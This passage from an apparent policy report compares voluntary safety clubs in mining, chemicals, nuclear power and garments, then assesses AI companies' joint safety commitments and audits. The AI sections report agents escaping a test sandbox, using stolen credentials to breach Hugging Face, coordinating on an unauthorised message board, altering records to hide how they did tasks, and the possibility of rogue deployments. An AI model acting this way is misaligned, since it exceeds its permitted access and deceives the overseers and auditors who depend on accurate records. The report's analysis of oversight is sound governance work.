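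Its chairman, Mark Cutifani, used to run Anglo American, an ICMM member. His deputy, Vicente Mello, works for the consultancy AECOM, according to *Global Tailings Management Institute introduces inaugural board of directors*. People who understand dams will often have worked for mining companies, so these careers alone don't discredit the institute. Who appoints and pays the auditors matters more. An extra certificate may add little if mining companies keep choosing their own auditors, whereas having the institute assign them would remove the incentive that was probably most harmful at Brumadinho.

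Governments could also make parts of the codes compulsory, as the US government did with the offshore industry's RP 75. IISD's *From Voluntary to Binding* examines how public authorities use mining standards in Brazil, Madagascar and Sweden.

### Failures in 2026

On 13 August 2026 a tailings dam collapsed at a Samancor chrome mine near Brits, South Africa. The collapse injured one person and killed nobody, partly because railway lines and small embankments held back the sludge (Stoddard, 2026, *Slimes dam collapse raises safety and transparency issues anew*). The dam had shown signs of trouble. Earthworks' *Another Tailings Disaster in South Africa* (2026) reports that the dam was missing from the government's register of dams. Samancor was not among the members ICMM listed in 2016.

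In November, tailings slid at an iron-ore mining complex in India (Petley, 2026, *The 18 November 2026 tailings landslide at Kirandul in India*). Neither accident is much evidence of whether ICMM's rules work. But the Brits collapse suggests that some dangerous dams lie outside both voluntary schemes and basic government oversight, so we can't infer much about the industry as a whole from a high rate of conformity among ICMM's members.

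Dam failures are also only one of the ways a mine can kill many people at once. ICMM found that two catastrophic failures caused a third of the mining deaths it counted in 2025 (Cassels, 2026, *ICMM warns critical control failures driving mining’s deadliest incidents*). A mine can conform fully to the tailings standard and still have a deadly underground collapse.

### What conformity figures leave out

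Published conformity data help people hold a company to its promises. An investor can see which dams are late and ask the chief executive why. But the data have three weaknesses as a measure of safety.

"Partial conformance" can mean that a dam lacks one consultation document or that it lacks a proper stability analysis. The two failings count equally in the overall rate.

The rate can also rise without any dam becoming safer. If a company owns ten dams, six of which conform, and sells two of the nonconforming ones to a company outside the club, its rate rises from 60% to 75%.

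The figures also depend on honest assessments. Vale had a certificate for the dam at Brumadinho, so the dam would have appeared as a success in a table of certified dams.

Comparing members with non-members would be more informative, but mining has no well-known equivalent of the statistical studies of Responsible Care. Simply counting collapses would not be enough, because ICMM's members are large companies that may have had better engineers before they joined, and large failures are too rare to reveal a moderate improvement within a few years.

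Satellite radar could avoid some of these problems because it can detect small movements in a dam's surface without relying on the owner or auditor. Researchers could compare how these movements changed at ICMM members' dams and at similar non-member dams before and after each deadline. Movement is an imperfect sign of danger, since some dams settle harmlessly and others fail with little warning, but it would be better evidence than companies' own reports.

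## Which conditions separate effective clubs from symbolic ones

Each hazardous industry has had too few clubs to show which features make a club work, so it helps to compare programmes across industries. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that those with more rigorous internal rules and checks improved their members' environmental and financial performance more. An earlier, smaller meta-analysis by Darnall and Sides (2008) had a similar result. Non-members improved more than members on average, and the gap was wider where members monitored themselves.

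These results favour strict clubs, but they don't show which of the clubs' rules matter, because sponsors that require audits often require disclosure and penalties too. Strict clubs may also attract firms that already planned to improve. Combining many studies does not remove that bias if the studies share it.

The effects also tend to be small. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, conclude that voluntary programmes can at best modestly supplement regulation, and that the most effective ones are backed by community pressure and a threat of regulation. Their review mainly covers programmes that governments run or negotiate, so it is less direct evidence about trade associations. Morgenstern and Pizer, in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, reach a similar view from seven programmes on three continents, and think deep cuts in pollution require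 mandatory rules.

A programme's total effect also depends on how many firms join. Coglianese and Nash use a framework from Coglianese and Borck (2009), in *Voluntary Environmental Programs*:

$$\text{total effect}=\text{number of participants}\times\text{average effect on each}$$

In Potoski and Prakash's study of compliance with US air pollution law, only 151 of 3,709 facilities were certified to the ISO 14001 environmental standard. They estimate that certification cut the time a facility spent in breach by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 14. Because so few facilities were certified, the average improvement across all 3,709 was only 0.3 points.

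The 7.7-point estimate depends heavily on the correction for who joined. Certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a raw gap of about one point. The model therefore implies that certified facilities would have been in breach about 19% of the time without the standard. That is possible, since facilities with mixed records were the most likely to join, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

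Two other studies also find an improvement. *Covenants with weak swords* finds that, among more than 3,000 facilities, certified ones cut their emissions more than others. Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* finds that the standard attracted companies that already performed better, then improved their performance further. The three studies disagree about who joined.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when US industrial facilities kept a promise to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them closely and when they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it, which is discouraging for a club that hopes to reform its worst members. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace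 traditional enforcement.

### Two safety clubs in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands responded with two clubs. More than 200 companies, many of them European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two global trade unions. North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had 29 members and no union signatories.

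Both clubs arranged inspections of their members' supplier factories and required members to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. They differed most in who could enforce the brands' own promises. The Accord let unions take a brand to binding arbitration. The unions brought two cases in 2016, and one ended in a $2.3 million settlement. Workers had no comparable right under the Alliance.

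By the end of 2018 the Alliance reported that its factories had finished 93% of the required repairs, and the Accord reported about 90%. The Accord's binding arbitration made no visible difference to the repair rate. The comparison is rough because the figures come from the clubs themselves, the Accord covered more than twice as many factories, and some factories supplied members of both. The Accord also lasted longer. Its signatories replaced it with new agreements, while the Alliance closed after five years.

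An experiment by Boudreau (2024) at 84 factories gives firmer evidence about one part of the Alliance's work. The brands enforced a legal requirement for safety committees at some of the factories, chosen at random. Those factories complied better with the law and improved slightly on measures of safety.

In both clubs, the members were customers of the factories that had to change. Nash suggested in 2002 that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. Evidence from Responsible Care supports this. In interviews Nash describes at 16 mid-sized chemical companies, the code's effect on the companies' own practices ranged from almost nothing to a new way of thinking, yet all 16 had begun auditing the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals. A company pays for improvements at its own plant but can make its suppliers pay for theirs. Members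 of most safety clubs cannot use this method on one another because they are competitors, not customers.

### Eight candidate conditions

Theory and the industry cases suggest eight conditions that might make a club effective. The evidence for them is very uneven.

*Members suffer from each other's accidents.* The evidence that this condition makes clubs effective is weak, though it does more to explain why they form. INPO is the best supporting case, since its members feared that one more accident could ruin them all. But chemical companies had a similar fear after Bhopal, and their club did not reduce pollution. ISO 14001 also seems to help facilities that share no particular danger.

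*Someone able to act can see each member's performance.* In Chile, satellites showed which companies were clearing forest, and foreign buyers could respond. Potoski and Prakash report that a project rating pulp and paper mills in India improved the largest and dirtiest mills but not the cleanest. Visible performance is probably necessary but clearly not sufficient. The best counterexample is Peach Bottom, where the chief executive saw INPO's ratings for two years and changed little. The evidence for this condition is moderate.

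*Reviewers are independent of the member they review.* This is the best-supported of the eight conditions because of the Gujarat trial, although the trial changed the auditors' pay and checked their work at the same time. Responsible Care required outside certification from 2005 without a clear effect on average pollution or accidents, but its members still chose and paid their auditors, so the case counts against the usual kind of outside audit more than against independence. The chemical distributors' association instead used one outside firm for all its members, so none could choose a lenient auditor. By April 2000 that firm had completed more than 120 audits and found only three companies that needed a second audit, either because most distributors followed the code or because the audits were easy to pass.

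*Penalties rise with the offence, and expulsion harms the expelled member.* Laboratory groups with punishment usually contribute more, and the distributors' expulsions are the best example from industry. ISO 14001 is the best counterexample, since it appears to help despite weak penalties. The laboratory evidence is strong, while evidence from other settings is moderate. In Gujarat, accurate audits mostly changed the behaviour of the extreme polluters that the regulator was likely to punish. A scale of penalties that also covered moderate offences might have changed more plants.

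*A regulator stands behind the club.* Peach Bottom's managers changed only after the NRC closed the plant, and Short and Toffel's results are consistent with this. The Bangladeshi clubs are the best counterexample, because they got factories repaired where government inspection was weak. Their members could stop buying from a factory, which may be as serious for it as a closure order. The evidence is moderate and comes from several industries, but none of it is experimental.

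*The member itself benefits from better safety.* The chemical distributors needed to satisfy suppliers who would otherwise inspect them, and a reactor that avoids unplanned shutdowns earns more. Macondo and Brumadinho are counterexamples, because both disasters cost the companies billions and that prospect had not made them careful enough. Firms evidently respond less to the benefit of avoiding a rare disaster than to one they receive every month. There is good evidence that firms respond to regular benefits, but such firms might have improved without a club.

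Rewards for joining a club are different from rewards for improving safety. Potoski and Prakash cite a finding that government inspections fell by 6.6% for participants in the 33/50 programme and rose by 8% for other firms, although the government had promised no special treatment. A firm could value having fewer inspections without reducing its pollution.

*Members are few and compete little on what the club regulates.* The evidence for this condition is weak. Members of a small club can watch one another more easily, and INPO's founders mostly did not compete for customers. But Japan's nuclear companies were also few, and their peer reviews did not prevent Fukushima. The Accord had more than 200 members, many of them direct rivals.

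*The club is separate from lobbying.* The best supporting case is the American Petroleum Institute (API), which both lobbied for the industry and set its standards. Industry officials themselves blamed this double role for undemanding standards. But an ordinary trade association ran the chemical distributors' code and still expelled members, which is the best counterexample. The evidence is again weak, and much of it comes from insiders' accounts of one organisation.

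The table sets these conditions against 12 programmes. The ratings are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Programme | Shared damage | Visible performance | Independent review | Real penalties | Regulator behind it | Safety pays | Few members, little rivalry | Separate from lobbying | Effect on members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably positive, size unknown |
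| WANO before 2011 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No benefit for pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care after 2005 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No clear effect |
| Chemical distributors | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Unmeasured |
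| ISO 14001, US | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Modest improvement |
| FSC in Chile | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Slower forest clearing |
| Forest labels in Sweden | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | None found |
| Offshore RP 75 before 2010 | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Unmeasured |
| ICMM before 2019 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unmeasured |
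| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Most repairs finished |
| Bangladesh Alliance | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Most repairs finished |

### Substitutes and inseparable conditions

Penalties can come from the club or from outsiders. King writes in a Tuck School of Business article that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. edie's *The role of self-regulation* reports a similar argument, that the most effective schemes had their own penalties, faced a credible threat of regulation or offered the greatest rewards. In the cases here, outside pressure came from campaigners and buyers in Chile, from suppliers for the chemical distributors, and from an insurer for INPO.

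Detection has no such substitute. Let $s$ be what a member saves by shirking, $q$ the chance that the people who can punish it find out, $F_c$ the club's penalty and $F_o$ the penalty from outsiders. Following the rules is cheaper when

$$q\,(F_c+F_o)>s$$

In the ten-firm game, the penalty had to exceed $6 million if audits caught half of all shirkers. If expulsion from a club costs a member $2 million, outsiders would need to add more than $4 million. The two penalties add together, so either can replace the other. But their sum is multiplied by $q$, the chance of detection, so no penalty is large enough if shirking is never detected. At Brumadinho, Vale had a great deal to lose, but the certificate hid the danger from the people who could have penalized the company.

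The existing evidence is too limited to separate the effects of several conditions. Only five rows of the table have a comparison with non-members that tried to correct for who joined: the two for Responsible Care, ISO 14001, and the forest labels in Chile and Sweden. Estimating eight separate effects would take at least nine such programmes, even if the conditions never interacted. The two programmes with a measured improvement, ISO 14001 and FSC in Chile, are also the only two of the five where safety or good environmental practice clearly paid and the club was fully separate from lobbying. Either condition, or something else the two programmes have in common, could explain their success.

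We can't tell from these five programmes what a fully independent auditor would achieve, because four used outside auditors whom the members generally hired and the fifth used none. Evidence on the effect of fully independent auditing has to come from Gujarat.

The list also has no condition on what the reviewers examine. A club could meet all eight conditions and still not inspect for a danger such as the tsunami risk at Fukushima.

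### Is the list fitted to INPO?

INPO is the only programme in the table that meets every condition, but this may be partly because the conditions were drawn from INPO itself. The National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill used INPO as its model, and if INPO were the only case, even its irrelevant features would look like conditions for success.

Leaving INPO out shows which conditions depend on it for evidence. The trial in Indian factories still supports independent review, the laboratory games still support penalties, and the research on US air pollution still supports outside pressure. Flankova and colleagues' result is also unaffected, because it comes from environmental programmes. But the argument for having few members who compete little loses its best example, and shared damage remains mainly a reason to form a club. These two conditions should carry little weight in judging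 a new club.

A fairer test is whether the list predicts results that were unknown when it was written. King and Lenox blamed Responsible Care's poor results on missing penalties and outside checks before the club introduced certification. If they were right, members should have improved relative to other companies once certification began. King reports that research he and his colleagues published in 2005 found members more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But 2005 was the first year of compulsory certification, so the research can hardly have measured its effect. The later studies found no clear improvement, so the prediction failed, unless the fault lay in letting members choose their auditors. That explanation is plausible, and the Gujarat trial supports it, but it was proposed after the results were known.

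Apart from INPO, the evidence is also almost entirely about routine pollution, forests, injuries and building repairs. Preventing a rare catastrophe may require different things, such as engineers who will question a design that has never failed. edie's article advises particular care in relying on voluntary approaches where the outcome could be catastrophic. INPO is the main evidence that a club can help in an industry with that risk.

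## Joint safety commitments by AI companies and how far they were kept

Frontier AI companies have made joint safety commitments since 2023, but they don't yet have a club that inspects its members. Researchers have tried to find out whether the companies kept their commitments, mostly by reading the companies' own publications.

| Arrangement | Companies | Main promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
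| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 | Eight pledges on testing, security and openness | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | 6 by the end of 2024 | Joint work on safety and standards | Nobody inspects members |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Mainly the company itself |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | 6 | Four layers of controls and audits | An auditor the company hires, and its own board |

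### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities by having their own staff and outsiders attack them ("red-teaming")
- share information about risks with governments and one another
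- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who find security flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated content
- report what their models can and can't do
- research the risks to society
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer

At first the pledges covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose next model fell short of GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. But it never set up a way to monitor the pledges, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

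Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Meta and Amazon joined later. The Forum works on safety and industry standards, but it does not inspect or punish members.

The Seoul commitments, which companies began signing at an international AI summit in May 2024, went further. Each company agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risks and a plan for what to do if a model reached them. If it could not reduce the risk enough, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Members of Responsible Care never had to promise anything so demanding. But AI companies choose their own thresholds, much as chemical companies chose their own targets, so a company can avoid having to hold back a model by setting a threshold high or describing it vaguely.

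### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump on 29 September 2026, after a series of security incidents involving AI agents. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not join them. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, which has four layers:

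1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities, in areas such as hacking and biological threats, and for alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. It must also ensure that they don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
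4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. At the time, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

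Trump then formed a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). On 3 December it met the six companies, and they agreed on the first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Step for each company | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
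| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Have independent directors review compliance (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House statement quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the standards as "internal". If that means each company writes its own, the six audits may be as hard to compare as those in the first round of offshore audits.

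The Joint Commitment still improves on the earlier promises because it requires an outside audit. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the findings go to the company's own board. Responsible Care's members also chose their own auditors after 2005, without any clear benefit.

### The planned Standards Authority

Three of the six companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also planning a body that could set common standards. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokers. The three companies were already discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for joint testing and auditing that September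 (The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The three companies had wanted the government to take part. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

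In late September they were therefore planning to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch.

The Authority's four planned tasks are to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the companies' earlier promises into specific standards, and decide who is qualified to audit an AI company. The last two address the weakest parts of the existing commitments. A promise to "report limitations" is hard to audit until somebody defines what an adequate report contains.

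Other parts of the plan are unsettled:

- The working group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group think it has too few resources.
- The rules for membership are also undecided. The planners do not expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough.
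- The companies have not said what the Authority could do to a member that broke the rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

These gaps make FINRA a misleading comparison. US law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Without compulsory membership, penalties or a supervisor, the new Authority would be closer to the Center for Offshore Safety as it was before federal rules required operators to use auditors it had accredited.

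Some candidates for senior posts have experience outside the companies. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre but sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some candidates had not been approached when the list leaked, so it is weak evidence of how independent the Authority would be.

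### What the compliance scores measure

Wang and colleagues checked the 2023 pledges in the most detail. They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They gave each of the 16 companies a point for an indicator only if documents the company had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

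The 16 companies earned an average of 53% of the 30 available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on the pledge to protect model weights, which had three indicators. They averaged 17% on it, and 11 of them scored zero.

The scores measure disclosure more than safety. Only the pledge on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. A zero can therefore mean either that a company did nothing or that it did not publish what it did. A high score also does not prove that a company acts safely. OpenAI ranked first, but its agents later broke into the code repository Hugging Face during a safety test.

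Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because a company has either published a framework or not. Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, had not published one by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Not all 12 published frameworks can be credited to the summit, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published versions before it.

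Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored those 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they consider natural for such a young field. More seriously, they found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

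An auditor with access to internal records could learn more than these researchers did. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they followed their own frameworks (*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025)). For most other companies, it was often unclear whether they did.

### Signatories and non-signatories

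None of these studies scored companies that had not signed. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, including some that did not sign the earlier commitments. Seven experts graded them on 37 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, governance and current harms, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

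| Company | Grade | Score | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Signed | Signed |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | – | Signed |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | – | – |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | – | Signed |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | – | – |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – | Signed |

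The four companies that signed the White House commitments average 2.07, and the other five average 0.64. The gap is probably mostly a selection effect rather than a result of the commitments. The White House was dealing with leading American companies, several of which already had safety teams. Of the other five, four are Chinese or French, and the fifth, xAI, was founded only in 2023.

The Seoul commitments show how easily such a comparison can mislead. Their signatories average 1.45, and the two companies that didn't sign average 0.67. But the three companies that signed the Seoul commitments and not the White House ones average 0.62, slightly less than the two that signed neither. With so few companies, this doesn't prove that the Seoul commitments had no effect, but the gap between signatories and non-signatories is no evidence that they had one. The index also began after both sets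 of commitments, so it can't show whether signatories were already improving faster than other companies before they signed.

Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The other ten companies must have averaged below 50%. This comparison has the same problem, because the Forum's members are large companies that build advanced models, whereas some of the others barely develop models, so several of the pledges hardly fit their business.

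Like the other studies, the index relies heavily on documents. A company can gain credit by publishing a fuller framework, as Meta did, or by answering the institute's survey. The index also considers whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

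### Rewriting the promise to stop

The clearest evidence on whether companies kept their promises concerns the most demanding one, to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

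A company can abandon a promise by rewriting its framework and still comply with the new version. An auditor who checks conduct only against the current version would find nothing wrong. Audits under the Joint Commitment could also miss such changes, unless the standards limit how companies may revise their frameworks.

The companies reasonably argue that a company that stops alone takes the whole loss, while a less careful competitor may build the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and Hassabis has said he would support one. But all three would require several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together under terms that all could verify. The companies face the same free-rider problem that clubs are supposed to solve. The earlier pledges were therefore weakest in the situation they were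 written for, when stopping would put a company at a disadvantage.

### The case for the commitments and against them

Supporters see the commitments as a beginning, and Zuckerberg called the Joint Commitment "a start". Huang argued that safety and innovation do not conflict, and Trump argued that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. Voluntary rules also let companies try different methods before a law requires one of them. In a Cato Institute commentary, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the agreement in many ways a positive step that leaves important questions open.

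Critics doubt that companies will police themselves. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI. Some people in the industry worry that the Standards Authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who would have little say in its rules. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body to answer public concern without solving the problem.

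The record so far supports the critics on enforcement, since eight companies ignored the Seoul deadline for a framework and four of the leaders weakened their pause pledges without any penalty from the other signatories. The commitments may still have achieved something, because several companies published their first safety framework only after promising to do so in Seoul, and outsiders can now criticise the contents. Complexity is a good reason to employ expert auditors, as nuclear companies do through INPO, but it does not justify letting each AI company choose its own auditors.

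## How frontier AI scores on the conditions

Frontier AI doesn't yet have a club that inspects its members, so these scores describe the conditions such a club would face if it started in December 2026. Its likely members are the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment. As with the older programmes, a condition counts as partly met if it holds only weakly or only for some companies.

### Shared harm from accidents: partly met

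OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026 is the best test so far of whether AI companies share a reputation. Its models left a supposedly "highly isolated" test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, as Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) report in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*. If reputation is shared, the incident should have harmed OpenAI's competitors too.

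The OpenAI incident also drew political attention to other AI developers. Within days, six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits for every developer of the most powerful models, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website. An August article, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), treated the OpenAI incident and one at Anthropic as a single problem. But OpenAI also faced a Senate investigation of its own, TechSpot reported.

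Share prices are weaker evidence. On 14 September Nvidia fell 3.3%, AMD 4%, and Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). AI executives' calls to slow development triggered the falls. Chipmakers sell less if development slows, so investors were probably reacting to the prospect of a slowdown. This differs from the effect Barnett and King measured after chemical accidents.

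Opinion polls don't settle the question either. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that 80% of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows, but the article came out in April, before the incident.

Unlike a chemical leak, an AI accident can even help the company involved by advertising its products. An article in Lawfare argues that the breach also served as a product demonstration, although OpenAI did not intend it to.

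### Measured, visible performance: partly met

Some AI companies now publish information that counts against them. In its 186-page risk report of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters that guard against chemical and biological misuse, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so it could not have disclosed it in previous reports.

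The evaluation group METR has also found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic's February report argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, based on other evidence. It also agreed that the risk was low in August, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

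Outsiders have less evidence about the other companies. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes five reviews of company risk reports since October 2025, all of them about Anthropic.

The closest thing to a common inspection was a trial that METR ran in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", one that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says that it gave each company a private report and tried not to invite comparisons between companies in the public one. INPO, by contrast, showed chief executives one another's ratings.

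The Hugging Face investigation shows how much can stay hidden. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that around 700 had taken part in the attack. Some agents had experimented with altering their records to conceal how they completed tasks, so AI auditors, unlike mine auditors, have to worry about being misled by the system they inspect as well as by the company. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had not kept about 10% of the logs, and the investigators did not get access to the internal model mainly responsible for starting the attack.

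### Independent reviewers: partly met

The Joint Commitment requires an outside auditor but lets each company choose its own, so it scores the same as Responsible Care after 2005, when chemical companies hired their own certifiers.

METR's work is better than this arrangement suggests, although its terms have varied:

| Review | What METR saw | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
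| Four-company trial, February–March 2026 | Internal models and confidential information | Could redact its own information or withdraw silently, but not veto the report |
| Anthropic's misalignment risks, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Extensive confidential data | Could redact confidential information, and removed most of the key evidence |

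Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who wrote the October review for METR, expect different terms in future. Anthropic has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and has agreed that METR will publish its risk assessments. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

But METR still depends on companies for access. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships with them influenced the design of its four-company trial and how hard it pushed back on redactions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies in July 2026 usually granted access at their own discretion, one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement. Factories in Gujarat, by contrast, could not dismiss their auditors.

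Current auditing methods are a further limit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice at the first level and think the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They also recommend standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and urge research into other ways to pay auditors.

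A dispute at OpenAI raises doubts about whether employees can talk freely to reviewers. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, but did not give details. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

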